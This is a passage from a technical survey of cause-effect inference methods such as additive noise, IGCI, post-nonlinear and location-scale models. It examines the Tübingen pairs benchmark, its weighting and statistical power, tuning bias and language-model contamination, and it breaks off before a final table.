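Schultheiss and Bühlmann note that RESIT's independence tests may lack power in small samples. The problem grows with the number of predictors in each test, partly because observations lie farther apart in higher dimensions. The median distance between two observations is about 0.95 with a single Gaussian predictor of variance 1, but about 5.2 with 14 such independent predictors, as in the first round of RESIT on 15 variables. If the median distance sets the kernel width, the kernel for 14 predictors is almost flat along any one of them. HSIC then mainly detects linear dependence, which least-squares regression has already removed from the residuals.

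A narrower kernel does not solve the problem. With one predictor, half of all pairs of observations lie within 0.95 of each other, but with 14 predictors, only about five pairs in a billion do. A sample of 500 has about 125,000 pairs, so almost certainly none would be close enough to compare.

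## The Tübingen cause-effect pairs and what the scores show

Most of the results so far concern simulated data, where the researcher knows the causal direction. To test the methods on real measurements, researchers use the Tübingen cause-effect pairs, a public collection of two-variable datasets whose direction they take as known. The collection began with the eight datasets from the 2008 competition, which Mooij and colleagues used to try their early regression method. It grew to 86 pairs by 2014, and then to 100 pairs from 37 sources in version 1.0, which Mooij and colleagues documented that year. Later versions have 108 pairs.

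### How the pairs got their answers

Mooij and colleagues selected datasets in which the causal direction should be clear from what the variables mean and how the data arose. They also looked for a few hundred observations per pair and a significant causal relationship. Intervening on each variable to see whether the other one changes would be the surest way to settle the direction, but this is rarely possible, often because the system that produced the data no longer exists.

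For one pair, the causal direction is known from an intervention. Experimenters generated artificial faces on a 15-step scale from female to male and asked people which sex they saw. The experimenters set each face's position on the scale, so the position caused the answer.

For most pairs, the labeled causal direction is based on common sense. For example, Joris Mooij collected the sizes and monthly rents of 666 rooms and apartments from a Dutch website for students. Size is the cause because a larger apartment costs more to rent, while raising the rent doesn't add floor space.

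The causal direction of other pairs is debatable. Five of them link the daily alcohol consumption of 345 men to blood tests for liver disorders. Drinking can damage the liver and change the test results, so the dataset labels alcohol as the cause. But body chemistry also affects how much people drink. For example, acetaldehyde builds up after drinking and causes flushing and sweating, which discourage people from drinking more. Mooij and colleagues could not rule out that one of the measured substances influences consumption, but they considered it unlikely.

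Some pairs probably violate the assumption of no confounders, selection or feedback. Access to clean water reduces infant mortality, but high mortality may also attract aid that pays for clean water. In a diabetes dataset that includes only women aged 21 or over, selection might explain part of the dependence between age and blood pressure. *Causal Discovery via Statistical Power (CDSP)* (2026) repeats the warning that the official directions do not come from interventions. An answer marked wrong on such a pair may therefore result from a wrong label or a violated assumption.

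### Why related pairs count for less

Seven pairs come from the same sample of abalone. Age is the cause in all of them, and the effects are measures of size, such as length, diameter and shell weight. These measures are strongly correlated, so a method that gets one pair right will probably get the others right too. Counting them as seven separate successes would exaggerate the evidence.

Mooij and colleagues therefore weighted the pairs so that the weights of pairs from the same source add up to 1. Each abalone pair counts for 1/7, and the altitude and temperature pair counts for 1/6 because it is one of six from the German weather data. The Old Faithful pair is the only one from its source, so it has a weight of 1.

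The sum of the weights is the effective number of pairs. Mooij and colleagues give it as 37, one for each source. However, they tested only the 95 pairs in which both variables are single numbers. Two sources have no such pairs, so the weights of the 95 pairs add up to 35. A mistake on Old Faithful alone therefore lowers a method's accuracy by almost three percentage points.

### From 72% to 63%

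Two papers from 2014 report the main results for additive noise models. In both, the method used Gaussian process regression and chose the direction with the larger HSIC p-value.

| | Peters and colleagues | Mooij and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs in the collection | 86 | 100 |
| Pairs left out because a variable had several components | 5 | 5 |
| Stated effective number of pairs | 68 | 37 |
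| Weight of altitude and temperature | 1 | 1/6 |
| Accuracy when deciding every pair | 72 ± 6% | 63 ± 10% |

The weights changed more than the data between the two papers. Peters and colleagues reduced the weight of near-duplicates, such as eight pairs that relate life expectancy to latitude for different years and sexes. But they counted altitude and temperature as a full pair, even though other pairs came from the same weather stations. The later paper added pairs and gave the pairs from each source the same total weight. Neither paper reports scores using the other's weights, so we can't tell how much of the drop each change caused.

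Chance could also explain the drop, since the two results differ by only nine points and the margins are roughly one standard error. The later figure shows that the earlier margin of 6% relied on treating related pairs as nearly independent, not that the method became worse.

### Forced and ranked decisions

These accuracies come from forced decisions, in which the method must choose a direction for every pair. Mooij and colleagues counted a missing answer as wrong. They also evaluated ranked decisions, which take the method's confidence into account. For the p-value method, a larger p-value for the chosen direction means higher confidence.

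They summarized the ranking with the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC). Each pair gets a score that is high if the method is confident that X causes Y and low if it is confident that Y causes X. The AUC is the probability that a random pair in which X is the cause scores higher than a random pair in which Y is the cause. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking.

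Suppose a method is always right on the half of the pairs where it is confident, and guesses on the other half. Its accuracy is 75%. It can rank a pair where X causes Y and a pair where Y causes X in the wrong order only if it guessed on both, which happens a quarter of the time. Half of those rankings are wrong, so the AUC is 1 − 1/8 = 0.875. If the method's confidence were unrelated to whether it was right, the AUC would be 0.75, the same as the accuracy.

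The p-value method had an AUC of 0.74 ± 0.05, well above its accuracy of 63%, so its answers with high confidence scores were right more often than the others. The best entropy version of the ANM method had a higher accuracy, 69 ± 10%, but an AUC of only 0.68 ± 0.06, so its confidence scores barely helped identify which answers were right. Mooij and colleagues found no significant difference between the two methods on either measure.

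Peters and colleagues had instead reported a curve of accuracy at each level of confidence. The most confident 20% of decisions were all correct, but they covered only about 14 effective pairs. Mooij and colleagues stopped using such curves because readers easily read too much into the end based on few decisions.

### Whether 63% beats guessing

An accuracy of 63% on 35 effective pairs is like getting 22 out of 35 right. Guessing by coin toss would do at least that well about 9% of the time, so the result would not be significant even if this were the only method tested.

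Mooij and colleagues compared 37 methods. If each had chosen directions at random, independently of the others, we would expect the best one to score about 68%. Many of the methods are close variants, so the best score expected by chance is somewhat lower. Still, the top score in such a comparison is weak evidence that a method works.

A standard safeguard, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% significance level by the number of methods, which gives 0.05/37 = 0.00135. A result then has to lie about 3.2 standard errors from 50%. With n effective pairs, the standard error under guessing is 0.5/√n, so an accuracy of 65% is significant only if

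0.15 ≥ 3.2 × 0.5/√n,

which means n must be at least about 114. Mooij and colleagues estimate that about 120 weighted pairs would be needed, more than three times as many as they had. With 35 pairs, a method would have to get 28 of them right, or 80%.

The correction for 37 tests is arguably too strict for the p-value method, which Hoyer and colleagues proposed in 2008, before most of the pairs were in the collection. The method's AUC is also stronger evidence than its accuracy. If the benchmark is equivalent to 35 independent pairs, an AUC of 0.74 is about 2.4 standard errors above chance, which would be significant for a single planned test but not after the correction. Mooij and colleagues conclude that the benchmark is too small to show that any of the methods works.

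They relied partly on simulations to argue that the good results were not luck. They generated four sets of 100 pairs, with 1,000 observations per pair. The simulations deliberately violated the ANM: noise did not simply add to the effect, both variables had measurement error, and one set included a confounder. Across these sets and the real pairs, the HSIC methods scored between 63% and 85%. *Graph Dirichlet Energy for Fitting-Free Bivariate Causal Inference* (2026) lists RESIT at 77% to 87% in a table of published outputs for simulation sets with the same names.

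The method can tolerate moderate violations of its assumptions in simulations, but real mechanisms may not resemble the simulated ones. The real pairs gave the lowest score in the range.

### IGCI and the ratio of spread to range

The main alternative to additive noise models in the 2014 comparison was information-geometric causal inference (IGCI), which Daniušis and colleagues proposed in 2010. IGCI assumes that the effect Y is an exact, invertible function of the cause X, with no noise. It also assumes that the distribution of X is unrelated to where the function is steep or flat. Values of Y then tend to cluster where the function is flat, because a wide range of X produces a narrow range of Y there.

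To turn this into a rule, we rescale both variables to lie between 0 and 1. If f is a rising function and p is the density of X, IGCI assumes that

∫ log f′(x) p(x) dx = ∫ log f′(x) dx.

The left side equals H(Y) − H(X), the difference in entropy. The right side is negative unless f is a straight line, because f has an average slope of 1 and the average of a logarithm is never more than the logarithm of the average. The effect should therefore have the lower entropy. For example, if X is uniform and Y = X², then H(X) = 0 and H(Y) = log 2 − 1 = −0.31, so the rule correctly identifies Y as the effect.

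Mooij and colleagues tested many versions of IGCI. One of the best on the real pairs estimates each entropy as if the variable were Gaussian. After the rescaling, this amounts to dividing each variable's standard deviation by its range and choosing the variable with the smaller ratio as the effect. This version uses no information about how X and Y are related.

This version did no better than chance on the simulated data. It also fails in the example Y = X², where the ratio is 0.289 for X and 0.298 for Y, so it would choose X as the effect. Its success on the real pairs is therefore poor evidence for the theory behind IGCI.

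One conjecture is that the rule works because of the kinds of variables in the collection. The causes include the hour of the day and the day of the year, which are spread evenly over a fixed range. Evenly spread values have a ratio of about 0.29. Effects often combine many influences and have longer tails, which lower the ratio. It is about 0.15 in a sample of 1,000 Gaussian values. A rule that separates evenly spread variables from longer-tailed ones would do well on these pairs without detecting causation, and might fail on another collection.

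Other versions of IGCI were unstable. With the variables rescaled to the same range, adding noise with a standard deviation of 10⁻⁹ reduced the accuracy of two original versions to chance level. IGCI had been about 80% accurate in earlier evaluations. Mooij and colleagues suggest that the lower scores in their test could be due to their larger collection of pairs and more cautious weights. They call the better-than-chance results of some versions "somewhat of a mystery".

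### Scores from 2025 and 2026

Newer papers use different subsets of the pairs, and some ignore the weights. *Nonlinear Causal Discovery through a Sequential Edge Orientation Approach* (2025) applies a likelihood-ratio test for nonlinear ANMs to 98 pairs. The test's two versions, LRT-CV and LRT-SS, get 66.3% and 54.1% of all the directions right. These figures match 65 and 53 correct answers out of 98, so every pair apparently counts equally.

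*One Ruler* (Stienstra, 2026) compared several methods under the same rules, requiring each to decide every pair without tuning. SLOPE, by Alexander Marx and Jilles Vreeken, chooses the direction in which the data have the shorter description. RECI chooses the direction with the smaller regression error. Stienstra's own method sorts each variable by the other, takes the differences between neighbouring values and compresses them with bz2, an ordinary file compressor. A smooth relationship leaves small differences, which compress well.

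*FoundCause* (2026) introduces a neural network of the same name, trained on many simulated datasets to predict causal graphs. The paper compares it on 102 pairs with older methods, including DirectLiNGAM and SCORE, which is designed for nonlinear ANMs.

| Source | Method | Pairs | Weighted accuracy | Unweighted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mooij and colleagues | ANM with HSIC p-value | 95 | 63% | |
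| *Nonlinear Causal Discovery through a Sequential Edge Orientation Approach* | ANM, LRT-CV | 98 | | 66.3% |
| *FoundCause* | ANM, SCORE | 102 | 62.1% | 62.7% |
| *FoundCause* | DirectLiNGAM | 102 | 49.8% | 49.0% |
| *FoundCause* | RECI | 102 | 63.7% | 58.8% |
| *FoundCause* | SLOPPY | 102 | 69.8% | 60.3% |
| *FoundCause* | FoundCause | 102 | 68.4% | 76.5% |
| Stienstra | IGCI, uniform version | 102 | 66.1% | |
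| Stienstra | RECI | 102 | 70.7% | |
| Stienstra | Compression | 102 | 74.7% | 66.7% |
| Stienstra | SLOPE | 100 | 77.2% | 73% |

The better ANM results are still in the 60s, about the same as in 2014. None of the newer tests in the table reruns the original HSIC procedure, so we can only infer its standing in 2026 from related methods. Linear models do worse. DirectLiNGAM performs at chance level, and *Causal Discovery via Statistical Power (CDSP)* reports that LiNGAM got 44 of 100 pairs right, compared with 62 for the paper's own method.

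Several other methods score higher than the ANM methods, but their ranking depends on how the pairs are weighted. FoundCause scores well above SLOPPY if every pair counts equally, but slightly below it if related pairs count for less. RECI scores 70.7% in one paper and 63.7% in the other, although both used 102 pairs and the weights. That seven-point difference is as large as many of the differences between methods.

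Sampling error is also large. Stienstra gives a 95% interval of 63% to 85% for the compression method. That interval includes every weighted score in the table from RECI's 63.7% to SLOPE's 77.2%. On the 100 pairs that SLOPE and the compression method both answered, SLOPE got 73 right and compression got 67. They disagreed on 34 pairs, of which SLOPE got 20 right and compression got 14. If the two methods were equally good, a difference at least this large would arise by chance 39% of the time.

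Higher figures often come from averages over several benchmarks. *Residual-Based Causal Discovery via Pretrained In-Context Quantile Regression* (Klippert, Huynh and Marx, 2026) reports an average accuracy over 19 benchmarks of 90.0% for an extension of RESIT and 75.1% for CAM, a method based on additive noise. The Tübingen pairs are only one of those benchmarks, and most of the others are simulated, so these averages are weak evidence of accuracy on real pairs.

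### Tuning on the same hundred pairs

SLOPE can decline to answer when the evidence is weak. Its published accuracy was 82.4%, but Stienstra obtained 77.2% with forced decisions. The accuracy rose to 81.7% when Stienstra used the original authors' stored results and excluded the two pairs on which SLOPE had abstained.

Two pairs out of 100 could make this difference only because of their weights. For the accuracy to rise from 77.2% to 81.7%, they must have carried about 5.5% of the total weight, as we would expect if each were the only pair from its source. A researcher who gains five points by changing a setting may have only corrected the answers on two such pairs.

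Choosing settings after seeing the scores favors settings that benefited from this kind of luck. Suppose a method has ten settings, each with a true accuracy of 65%, and their errors on the benchmark are independent. With 35 effective pairs, the best setting would score about 77% on average. In practice, different settings get many of the same pairs wrong, so the bias is usually smaller, but it is always upward.

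According to Stienstra, the RECI paper reports the best result, 70.7%, from several ways of splitting the data and several types of function. When Stienstra fixed the type of function in advance, RECI scored only about 63% to 65%. Later papers often give RECI's score as 77.5%, a number that Stienstra could not find in the original paper. The closest match was 77.72%, the result of an ANM method on simulated data.

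Stienstra fixed the compression method's settings before running the benchmark, so there were none left to tune. But the reported p-value of 3.7 × 10⁻⁷ is too small. That is roughly the p-value for 76 correct answers on 102 independent pairs. The method got 68 right, and many of the pairs are related.

The compressor may also rely on the same kind of shortcut as IGCI. Replacing each value with its rank, which removes the shape of each variable's distribution, lowered the compressor's accuracy by 16 points. When Stienstra tested it on noise-free simulated data, where the theory predicts no preference for either direction, the average accuracy was 27.6%, with large differences between functions. Stienstra concludes that the score reflects both a real signal and an artefact of how the method rounds the data.

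Even researchers who never tune their own methods are influenced by choices that others made on the same pairs, because they tend to build on methods that did well there. A paper is also easier to publish if its score beats the previous ones. Mooij and colleagues wrote in 2014 that collecting more data should have priority over developing more methods. Since then, the collection has gained only eight pairs, while the number of methods has grown much faster.

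### Language models and the names of the variables

Large language models can also predict the causal direction of the benchmark's pairs, but they use different information. Emre Kıcıman and colleagues (2023) gave such models the names of the variables and reported high accuracy. Given the names "altitude" and "temperature", a model does not need the 349 measurements. ANM methods receive only the measurements.

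The comparison is especially awkward because people also based the official answers on what the variables mean. A language model that matches those answers has reproduced a human judgement about familiar quantities. This can be useful, for example when an analyst wants to add background knowledge to a statistical method, but it does not show that the model could infer a causal direction that nobody had written about.

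Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023) make this argument in *Causal Parrots* with the altitude example. People once had to learn from measurements that higher places are colder, but the fact is now in Wikipedia, which language models train on. In their view, a model can recite such causal facts without being able to derive them from data. They suggest that LiNGAM, by contrast, could find the direction from the measurements, but on the German weather data it wrongly inferred that temperature causes altitude.

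The models may also have been trained on the benchmark itself, and GPT-3.5 probably was. Kıcıman and colleagues gave it the first columns of the dataset's entries, including the row number and the variable names, and asked it to complete the rest. According to the survey *Emerging Synergies in Causality and Deep Generative Models* (2023), it reproduced 58% of the remaining cells and 19% of whole rows without error.

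The survey argues that memorization cannot explain all of the models' accuracy on the causal question, because that accuracy was well above these rates of recall. This is reasonable for word-for-word recall, but a model may have learned an answer from the benchmark without being able to reproduce the row, or learned the same fact from other texts. The recall test can't distinguish these possibilities from reasoning about the names.

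Later studies found similar problems in other causal benchmarks, which use whole graphs rather than pairs. *Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks* (2025) describes tests of whether models can reconstruct well-known causal graphs, and concludes that the results call those benchmarks into question. *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability* (2026) reports how many of a benchmark's variables each model could name. Five larger models named six or seven variables of a seven-variable graph, while the smaller models named one to six. The larger models did less well on a graph with 15 variables, of which several named only seven to nine.

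Changing the story can reduce the influence of stored knowledge. The 2023 survey describes a dataset by Jin and colleagues with stories that agree with common sense, contradict it or use meaningless names. For the Tübingen pairs, the closest equivalent would be to remove the names and give the model only the two columns of numbers. The task would then be the same as for an ANM method, and the model's accuracy could be compared with the scores in the table.

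## When the noise is not additive

Some of the wrong answers on the Tübingen pairs may come from small samples, and more data would correct those. But an ANM method can also give the wrong answer because the true mechanism does not simply add noise to a function of the cause. In that case, more data can strengthen the apparent evidence for the wrong answer.

### Wrong at every sample size

The earlier uniform example, Y = X + N, has an exact imitation in which Y is the cause. Let Y have the triangular density p(y) = (2 − |y|)/4 between −2 and 2, and let it produce X through

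X = Y/2 + (1 − |Y|/2)U,

where U is uniform on [−1, 1] and independent of Y. When Y equals y, X is uniform on an interval of length 2 − |y|, so its density there is 1/(2 − |y|). The joint density is

p(x, y) = (2 − |y|)/4 × 1/(2 − |y|) = 1/4.

The interval runs from y − 1 to 1 if y is positive, and from −1 to y + 1 if y is negative. Either way, it contains exactly the values of x for which x and y − x both lie between −1 and 1.

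In the uniform example, X and N are independent and uniform on [−1, 1], so the joint density is 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 over the same set of points. The two mechanisms therefore produce the same joint distribution.

An ANM method therefore infers that X is the cause, even if the cause is Y. With unlimited data, the residual Y − X is exactly independent of X. In the other direction, the mutual information between Y and the residual X − Y/2 is 0.31, as much as between two Gaussian variables with a correlation of 0.68. The wrong answer looks convincing, and only an experiment would reveal the error. If Y is the cause, setting Y to 1.5 would confine X to values between 0.5 and 1, whereas the ANM implies that X would not change.

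How strongly a one-way fit supports a causal direction depends on how often such imitations occur. If one pair of variables in ten has additive noise and one in 10,000 imitates it in the wrong direction, the odds are 1,000 to 1 that X is the cause. We cannot estimate these frequencies from a single pair, so anyone who relies on the additive noise principle has to assume that imitations are rare.

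The imitation is exact only because the density of Y matches the spread of X. If Y were uniform between −2 and 2 and the mechanism stayed the same, an ANM would fit in neither direction. RESIT still returns a direction when neither fits, so it can fail even when the imitation is not exact.

### Changes of scale

Many quantities vary by percentages rather than by fixed amounts. Suppose Y = X·E, where X and the noise E are positive and independent. The residual of Y is X times the deviation of E from its mean, so the residual's spread grows in proportion to X and no ANM fits from X to Y. Taking logarithms gives log Y = log X + log E, which is an ANM.

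An analyst who keeps the original units can infer the wrong direction. Suppose Y = X·E, where log X and log E are independent Gaussians with standard deviation 0.5. Then X = c√Y·E′, where c is a constant and E′ is independent of Y, so the spread of X's residuals grows only with the square root of Y. Raising log X by one standard deviation increases the spread of Y's residuals by 65%, while raising log Y by one standard deviation increases the spread of X's residuals by only 42%. The dependence is weaker in the wrong direction, so an analyst who compares the two directions will conclude that Y is the cause.

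In this example, taking logarithms gives the linear Gaussian case, where both directions fit equally well. The data therefore do not show the direction, and the apparent asymmetry came from the scale on which the variables were measured. If log E were not Gaussian, or if log Y depended nonlinearly on log X, taking logarithms would usually reveal the right cause.

When the noise is not additive, RESIT can choose the wrong direction almost every time. *On the Identifiability and Estimation of Causal Location-Scale Noise Models* (Immer, Schultheiss and colleagues, 2022) reports that RESIT found the right cause in every simulated pair with additive noise, but in only 2% of the pairs with multiplicative noise, far below the 50% expected from guessing.

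Taking logarithms can also make additive noise non-additive. Suppose Y = X + N, where X ranges from 10 to 100 and N has a standard deviation of 1. The standard deviation of log Y is about 0.1 when X is 10 and about 0.01 when X is 100.

Changing the scale of the cause never destroys the ANM from cause to effect, since f can absorb the change, but it can create a false asymmetry. Let V and N be independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1, and let Y = V + N, so that an ANM fits in both directions between V and Y. Suppose an instrument records W, the cube root of V, instead of V itself. The data satisfy the ANM Y = W³ + N, but no ANM fits from Y to W, because the cube root compresses large values and makes the spread of W depend on Y. An ANM method would therefore infer that W is the cause. Yet the data would have the same distribution if Y were the cause and W were the cube root of Y/2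 + M, where M is a Gaussian independent of Y with mean 0 and variance ½.

### The post-nonlinear model

The post-nonlinear model allows for an unknown scale. It assumes that

Y = h(f(X) + N),

where N is independent of X and h is invertible. Zhang and Hyvärinen interpret h as a distortion introduced by a sensor or some other step of measurement. Multiplicative noise is a special case in which h is the exponential function.

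Their five exceptional classes apply to the variables before any distortion. In the cube-root example, W is not Gaussian and Y is a nonlinear function of it, but the undistorted variable V has a linear Gaussian relationship with Y. The post-nonlinear model therefore fits in both directions, and a method based on it should report a tie.

To estimate the model, Zhang and Hyvärinen look for two functions, l₁ and l₂, that make the residual R = l₂(Y) − l₁(X) independent of X. If the model is correct, l₂ should undo the distortion h and l₁ should match f. They minimize the mutual information between X and R, which equals

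H(R) − E log|l₂′(Y)| + constant,

where H is entropy and E is the average. The second term prevents a false solution. Without it, we could lower the entropy as far as we liked by shrinking both functions towards zero. With it, halving both functions lowers the first term by log 2 and raises the second by the same amount.

Zhang and Hyvärinen represent the two functions with neural networks, then test whether the residual is independent of the presumed cause. They name a cause only if exactly one direction passes. An earlier version of the method got all eight pairs of the 2008 competition right.

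The post-nonlinear model is harder to fit than an ANM. Ordinary regression estimates the average of Y at each value of X, and in this model that average mixes the effects of f, h and the noise. Fitting the model by minimizing the dependence between X and the estimated noise avoids this problem, but *Rank-Based Causal Discovery for Post-Nonlinear Models* (2023) warns that minimizing dependence and then testing for it can cause overfitting and make the independence test give a wrong result.

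A strictly increasing h does not change the order of the observations, so the observation with the largest Y also has the largest f(X) + N. The proposed method can therefore estimate f from the ranks of Y, without knowing h and without using the dependence that we later want to test.

*Enabling Causal Discovery in Post-Nonlinear Models with Normalizing Flows* (2024) instead restricts the form of the distortion by building the inverse of h from a weighted sum of cumulative distribution functions. The sum is always invertible because these functions only rise, and with enough Gaussian components it can approximate any strictly increasing curve.

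### Noise whose spread depends on the cause

In the abalone data, the spread of shell lengths changes with age. A location-scale noise model allows for this by assuming that

Y = f(X) + g(X)N,

where g is positive and N is independent of X. An ANM is the special case in which g is constant.

Immer and colleagues asked when such a model can fit in both directions. Let ψ be the log density of Y, let ℓ be the log density of X given Y, and let G = gf′ + g′(y − f). Subscripts denote derivatives. If both directions fit, then wherever G is not zero,

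ψ″ + (g′/G)ψ′ + ℓ_yy + (g/G)ℓ_xy + (g′/G)ℓ_y = 0.

When g is constant, the terms with g′ vanish and this becomes Janzing and Steudel's equation for an ANM. At any fixed x, it is a first-order linear equation for ψ′. If we know the mechanism, the value and slope of ψ at one point therefore determine the entire distribution of Y. Immer and colleagues add that every x gives its own equation, and the same distribution must solve them all. They conclude that the direction is identifiable except in "pathological cases".

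Strobl and Lasko (2022) independently reached the same result in *Identifying Patient-Specific Root Causes with the Heteroscedastic Noise Model*, while trying to find what triggers a disease in an individual patient. According to *Skewness-Robust Causal Discovery in Location-Scale Noise Models* (2025), they also extended the result to many variables, with a condition on every arrow similar to the one Peters and colleagues used for ANMs.

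Immer and colleagues knew of no complete list of exceptions comparable to the post-nonlinear model's five classes. They quote a partial list for Gaussian noise from Khemakhem and colleagues (2021), which includes a joint density proportional to exp(−(x² + y² + x²y²)/2). For a fixed x, this is a Gaussian density in y with variance 1/(1 + x²), so Y = N/√(1 + X²). The density is symmetric in x and y, so X = M/√(1 + Y²) fits equally well.

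The triangular example is another exception. The mechanism from Y to X is a location-scale model with g(Y) = 1 − |Y|/2, and the mechanism from X to Y is an ANM. A method that uses the wider class should therefore report a tie, which is correct. The theorem excludes this example because it requires variables with unbounded ranges, and X is uniform.

With uniform noise, both directions can fit even when neither has a constant spread. Suppose (X, Y) is distributed evenly over a disc of radius 1. At each x, Y is uniform between −√(1 − x²) and √(1 − x²), and the same is true with x and y exchanged, so both directions fit. *Cause-Effect Inference in Location-Scale Noise Models* (Sun and Schulte, 2023) states a theorem that appears to exclude such ties, because it requires the spread to be constant in both directions if both fit with uniform noise. But the proof assumes that the density of the cause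 is flat, which is not true of the disc.

### Fitting the location-scale model

Immer and colleagues' method, LOCI, estimates f and g as f̂ and ĝ, then computes the standardized residual (Y − f̂(X))/ĝ(X). Dividing by ĝ(X) removes the change in spread. One version of LOCI tests these residuals for independence with HSIC and chooses the direction with the larger p-value, as RESIT does. Another version assumes Gaussian noise and chooses the direction whose fitted model gives the observed data the higher likelihood, or probability density.

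The table gives the percentage of correct answers in their simulations for the neural-network versions of LOCI. GRCI is Strobl and Lasko's algorithm, and CAM is a likelihood method for additive noise. The S-shaped functions are invertible, which makes the direction harder to find.

| Simulated noise | LOCI, likelihood | LOCI, independence | GRCI | CAM | RESIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
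| Additive, S-shaped function | 100 | 100 | 94 | 100 | 100 |
| Location-scale | 100 | 95 | 98 | 100 | 61 |
| Location-scale, S-shaped function | 100 | 89 | 87 | 53 | 6 |
| Multiplicative | 100 | 100 | 88 | 86 | 2 |

LOCI does at least as well as RESIT on additive noise and far better when the spread of the noise varies. However, all five settings belong to the class that LOCI assumes. On eight other benchmarks, which may violate LOCI's assumptions, its independence version averaged 76%, RESIT 71% and its likelihood version 63%. On one of the eight, the Tübingen collection, the independence version scored 60% and RESIT 57%.

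### Likelihood with the wrong noise distribution

The likelihood version of LOCI scores perfectly in the table but poorly on the other benchmarks. The user has to choose a noise distribution, and Sun and Schulte investigated how choosing the wrong one can cause this kind of failure.

If we fit a Gaussian location-scale model with unlimited data, the average log-likelihood of Y given X is

−½ log(2πe) − E log s(X),

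where s(X) is the standard deviation of Y at each value of X. The shape of the noise does not appear in this formula. If both variables have the same variance and we also treat the cause as Gaussian, the method simply chooses the direction with the smaller average log standard deviation.

When the noise is Gaussian, the formula gives the correct log-likelihood for the effect. If the noise is uniform, the formula's log-likelihood in the causal direction is too low by 0.18 per observation. In the wrong direction, the noise may be closer to Gaussian, which makes the shortfall smaller. If the difference between the two shortfalls is large enough, the wrong direction gets the higher score.

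In the triangular example, the joint distribution fits a location-scale model in both directions, so no method should favor either one. But under a fully Gaussian likelihood, the log-likelihood is 0.15 per observation higher with Y as the cause, because the triangular distribution of Y is closer to Gaussian than the uniform distribution of X. With 1,000 observations, the likelihood ratio would be about 10⁶⁶ to 1. An ANM method would confidently identify X as the cause from the same data.

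Sun and Schulte simulated a location-scale model, with ten datasets of 10,000 observations for each setting, and multiplied the noise by a factor between 0.1 and 10. CAREFL-M chooses the causal direction by likelihood, assuming Gaussian noise. CAREFL-H fits the same model but chooses by HSIC. When the true noise was Gaussian, both methods chose the correct direction every time. The table gives the results for uniform noise, with both variables rescaled to variance 1.

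| Noise factor | Average variance of effect given cause | Average variance of cause given effect | Correct by likelihood | Correct by independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.044 | 0.047 | 70% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 0.404 | 0.375 | 60% | 100% |
| 1 | 0.673 | 0.566 | 70% | 100% |
| 5 | 0.975 | 0.681 | 10% | 100% |
| 10 | 0.994 | 0.677 | 10% | 100% |

Likelihood does worst when the effect varies much more around its prediction than the cause does. Sun and Schulte attribute its failures mainly to this pattern combined with a wrong noise distribution.

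They then tested 336 more settings with non-Gaussian noise, such as uniform and exponential. In 289 of them (86%), the likelihood method was right less than half the time, whether or not the data was split. In 110 settings, it was never right. More data often lowered its accuracy. The independence method, using all the data for both steps, was right less than half the time in only six settings.

Most of the simulated datasets had the misleading pattern of variances, so these counts do not estimate how often the likelihood method fails in practice. Sun and Schulte found the same pattern in about 40% of the Tübingen pairs. On a simulation benchmark where the pattern was less common, the likelihood method scored 55% and the independence method 80%.

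Independence testing is robust here because the standardized residual does not depend on the assumed noise distribution. If we estimate the mean and standard deviation of Y correctly at every value of X, the residual equals the true noise up to a shift and a rescaling, so it is independent of X. However, independence testing needs more data. When the assumed noise distribution was right, likelihood did better than independence testing in 49 of 84 settings with 500 observations, but the two were almost equal with 5,000.

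This robustness to a wrong noise distribution does not extend to a wrong kind of mechanism. CAM and RESIT both assume additive noise, which is false for the multiplicative data in Immer and colleagues' table. On those data, CAM, which uses likelihood, infers the correct direction in 86% of pairs, while RESIT does so in 2%.

### A test based on skewness

Estimating both a mean and a spread is laborious, especially with many variables. Lin, Huang and colleagues (2024) avoid this in *A Skewness-Based Criterion for Addressing Heteroscedastic Noise in Causal Discovery* by assuming that the noise is symmetric. They look at how fast the log of the joint density changes with each variable.

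Suppose Y = f(X) + g(X)N, where N is symmetric around zero. At a fixed X, the density of Y is symmetric around f(X), so the slope of its logarithm takes positive and negative values of the same size equally often. The average of the cubed slope in the y direction is therefore zero, even if the spread varies with X. In the x direction, the average is usually not zero. The algorithm chooses the variable whose average is closer to zero as the effect. With several variables, it finds a sink this way, removes it and repeats, much as RESIT does.

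In the earlier example Y = X + cX² + N, with X and N standard Gaussians, the slope in the y direction is −N, whose cube averages zero. The slope in the x direction is −X + (1 + 2cX)N, whose cube averages −12c. With c = 0.1, the two averages are 0 and −1.2, so the method correctly chooses Y as the effect.

But the method can miss asymmetries that an ANM method would detect. If Y = tanh(X) + N and both X and N are Gaussian, the average in the x direction is also zero. The same is true of Y = X² + N, and more generally when X is symmetric around zero, the noise has constant spread, and the function is odd or even. Lin and colleagues exclude such cases by assumption and prove that they are exceptional among all possible models. In a finite sample, the signal would still be weak for models close to them.

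### Describing a mechanism by its velocity

*Distinguishing Cause from Effect with Causal Velocity Models* (Xi, Dance and colleagues, 2025) describes mechanisms by their causal velocity, which makes the model classes easy to compare. The causal velocity v(y, x) is the rate at which a particular case's Y would change if we raised its X slightly and left its noise unchanged. For a weather station, this is the change in temperature per metre of additional height.

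| Model | Velocity | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| ANM | f′(x) | All cases with the same x change at the same rate |
| Location-scale | f′(x) + (g′(x)/g(x))(y − f(x)) | The rate is a straight-line function of y |
| Post-nonlinear | A function of y times a function of x | The distortion speeds up or slows down all changes at a given y |

Xi and colleagues show that every velocity satisfies

∂/∂x log p(y | x) = −∂v/∂y − v · ∂/∂y log p(y | x).

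The noise distribution does not appear separately in this equation, so nobody has to specify it. Xi and colleagues estimate the derivatives of the log density from the data, fit a velocity in each direction, and choose the direction in which the equation holds more closely. They can use velocity families that neither an ANM nor a location-scale model can represent, such as one quadratic in y. The method's weak point is its estimate of the derivatives, which Xi and colleagues warn may be poor for some distributions in common benchmarks, even with only two variables.

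### What a wider class costs

Velocities show which classes contain the triangular mechanism from Y to X. The velocity of X is (1 − x)/(2 − y) when y is positive and (1 + x)/(2 + y) when y is negative. Both are straight-line functions of x, as a location-scale model requires. In a post-nonlinear model, the velocity must depend on x in the same way at every y, but here the numerator changes from 1 − x to 1 + x. The post-nonlinear model therefore fits only from X to Y, and gives the same wrong answer as an ANM if Y is the cause.

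The next table lists the directions in which each class fits the three examples from the beginning of this section.

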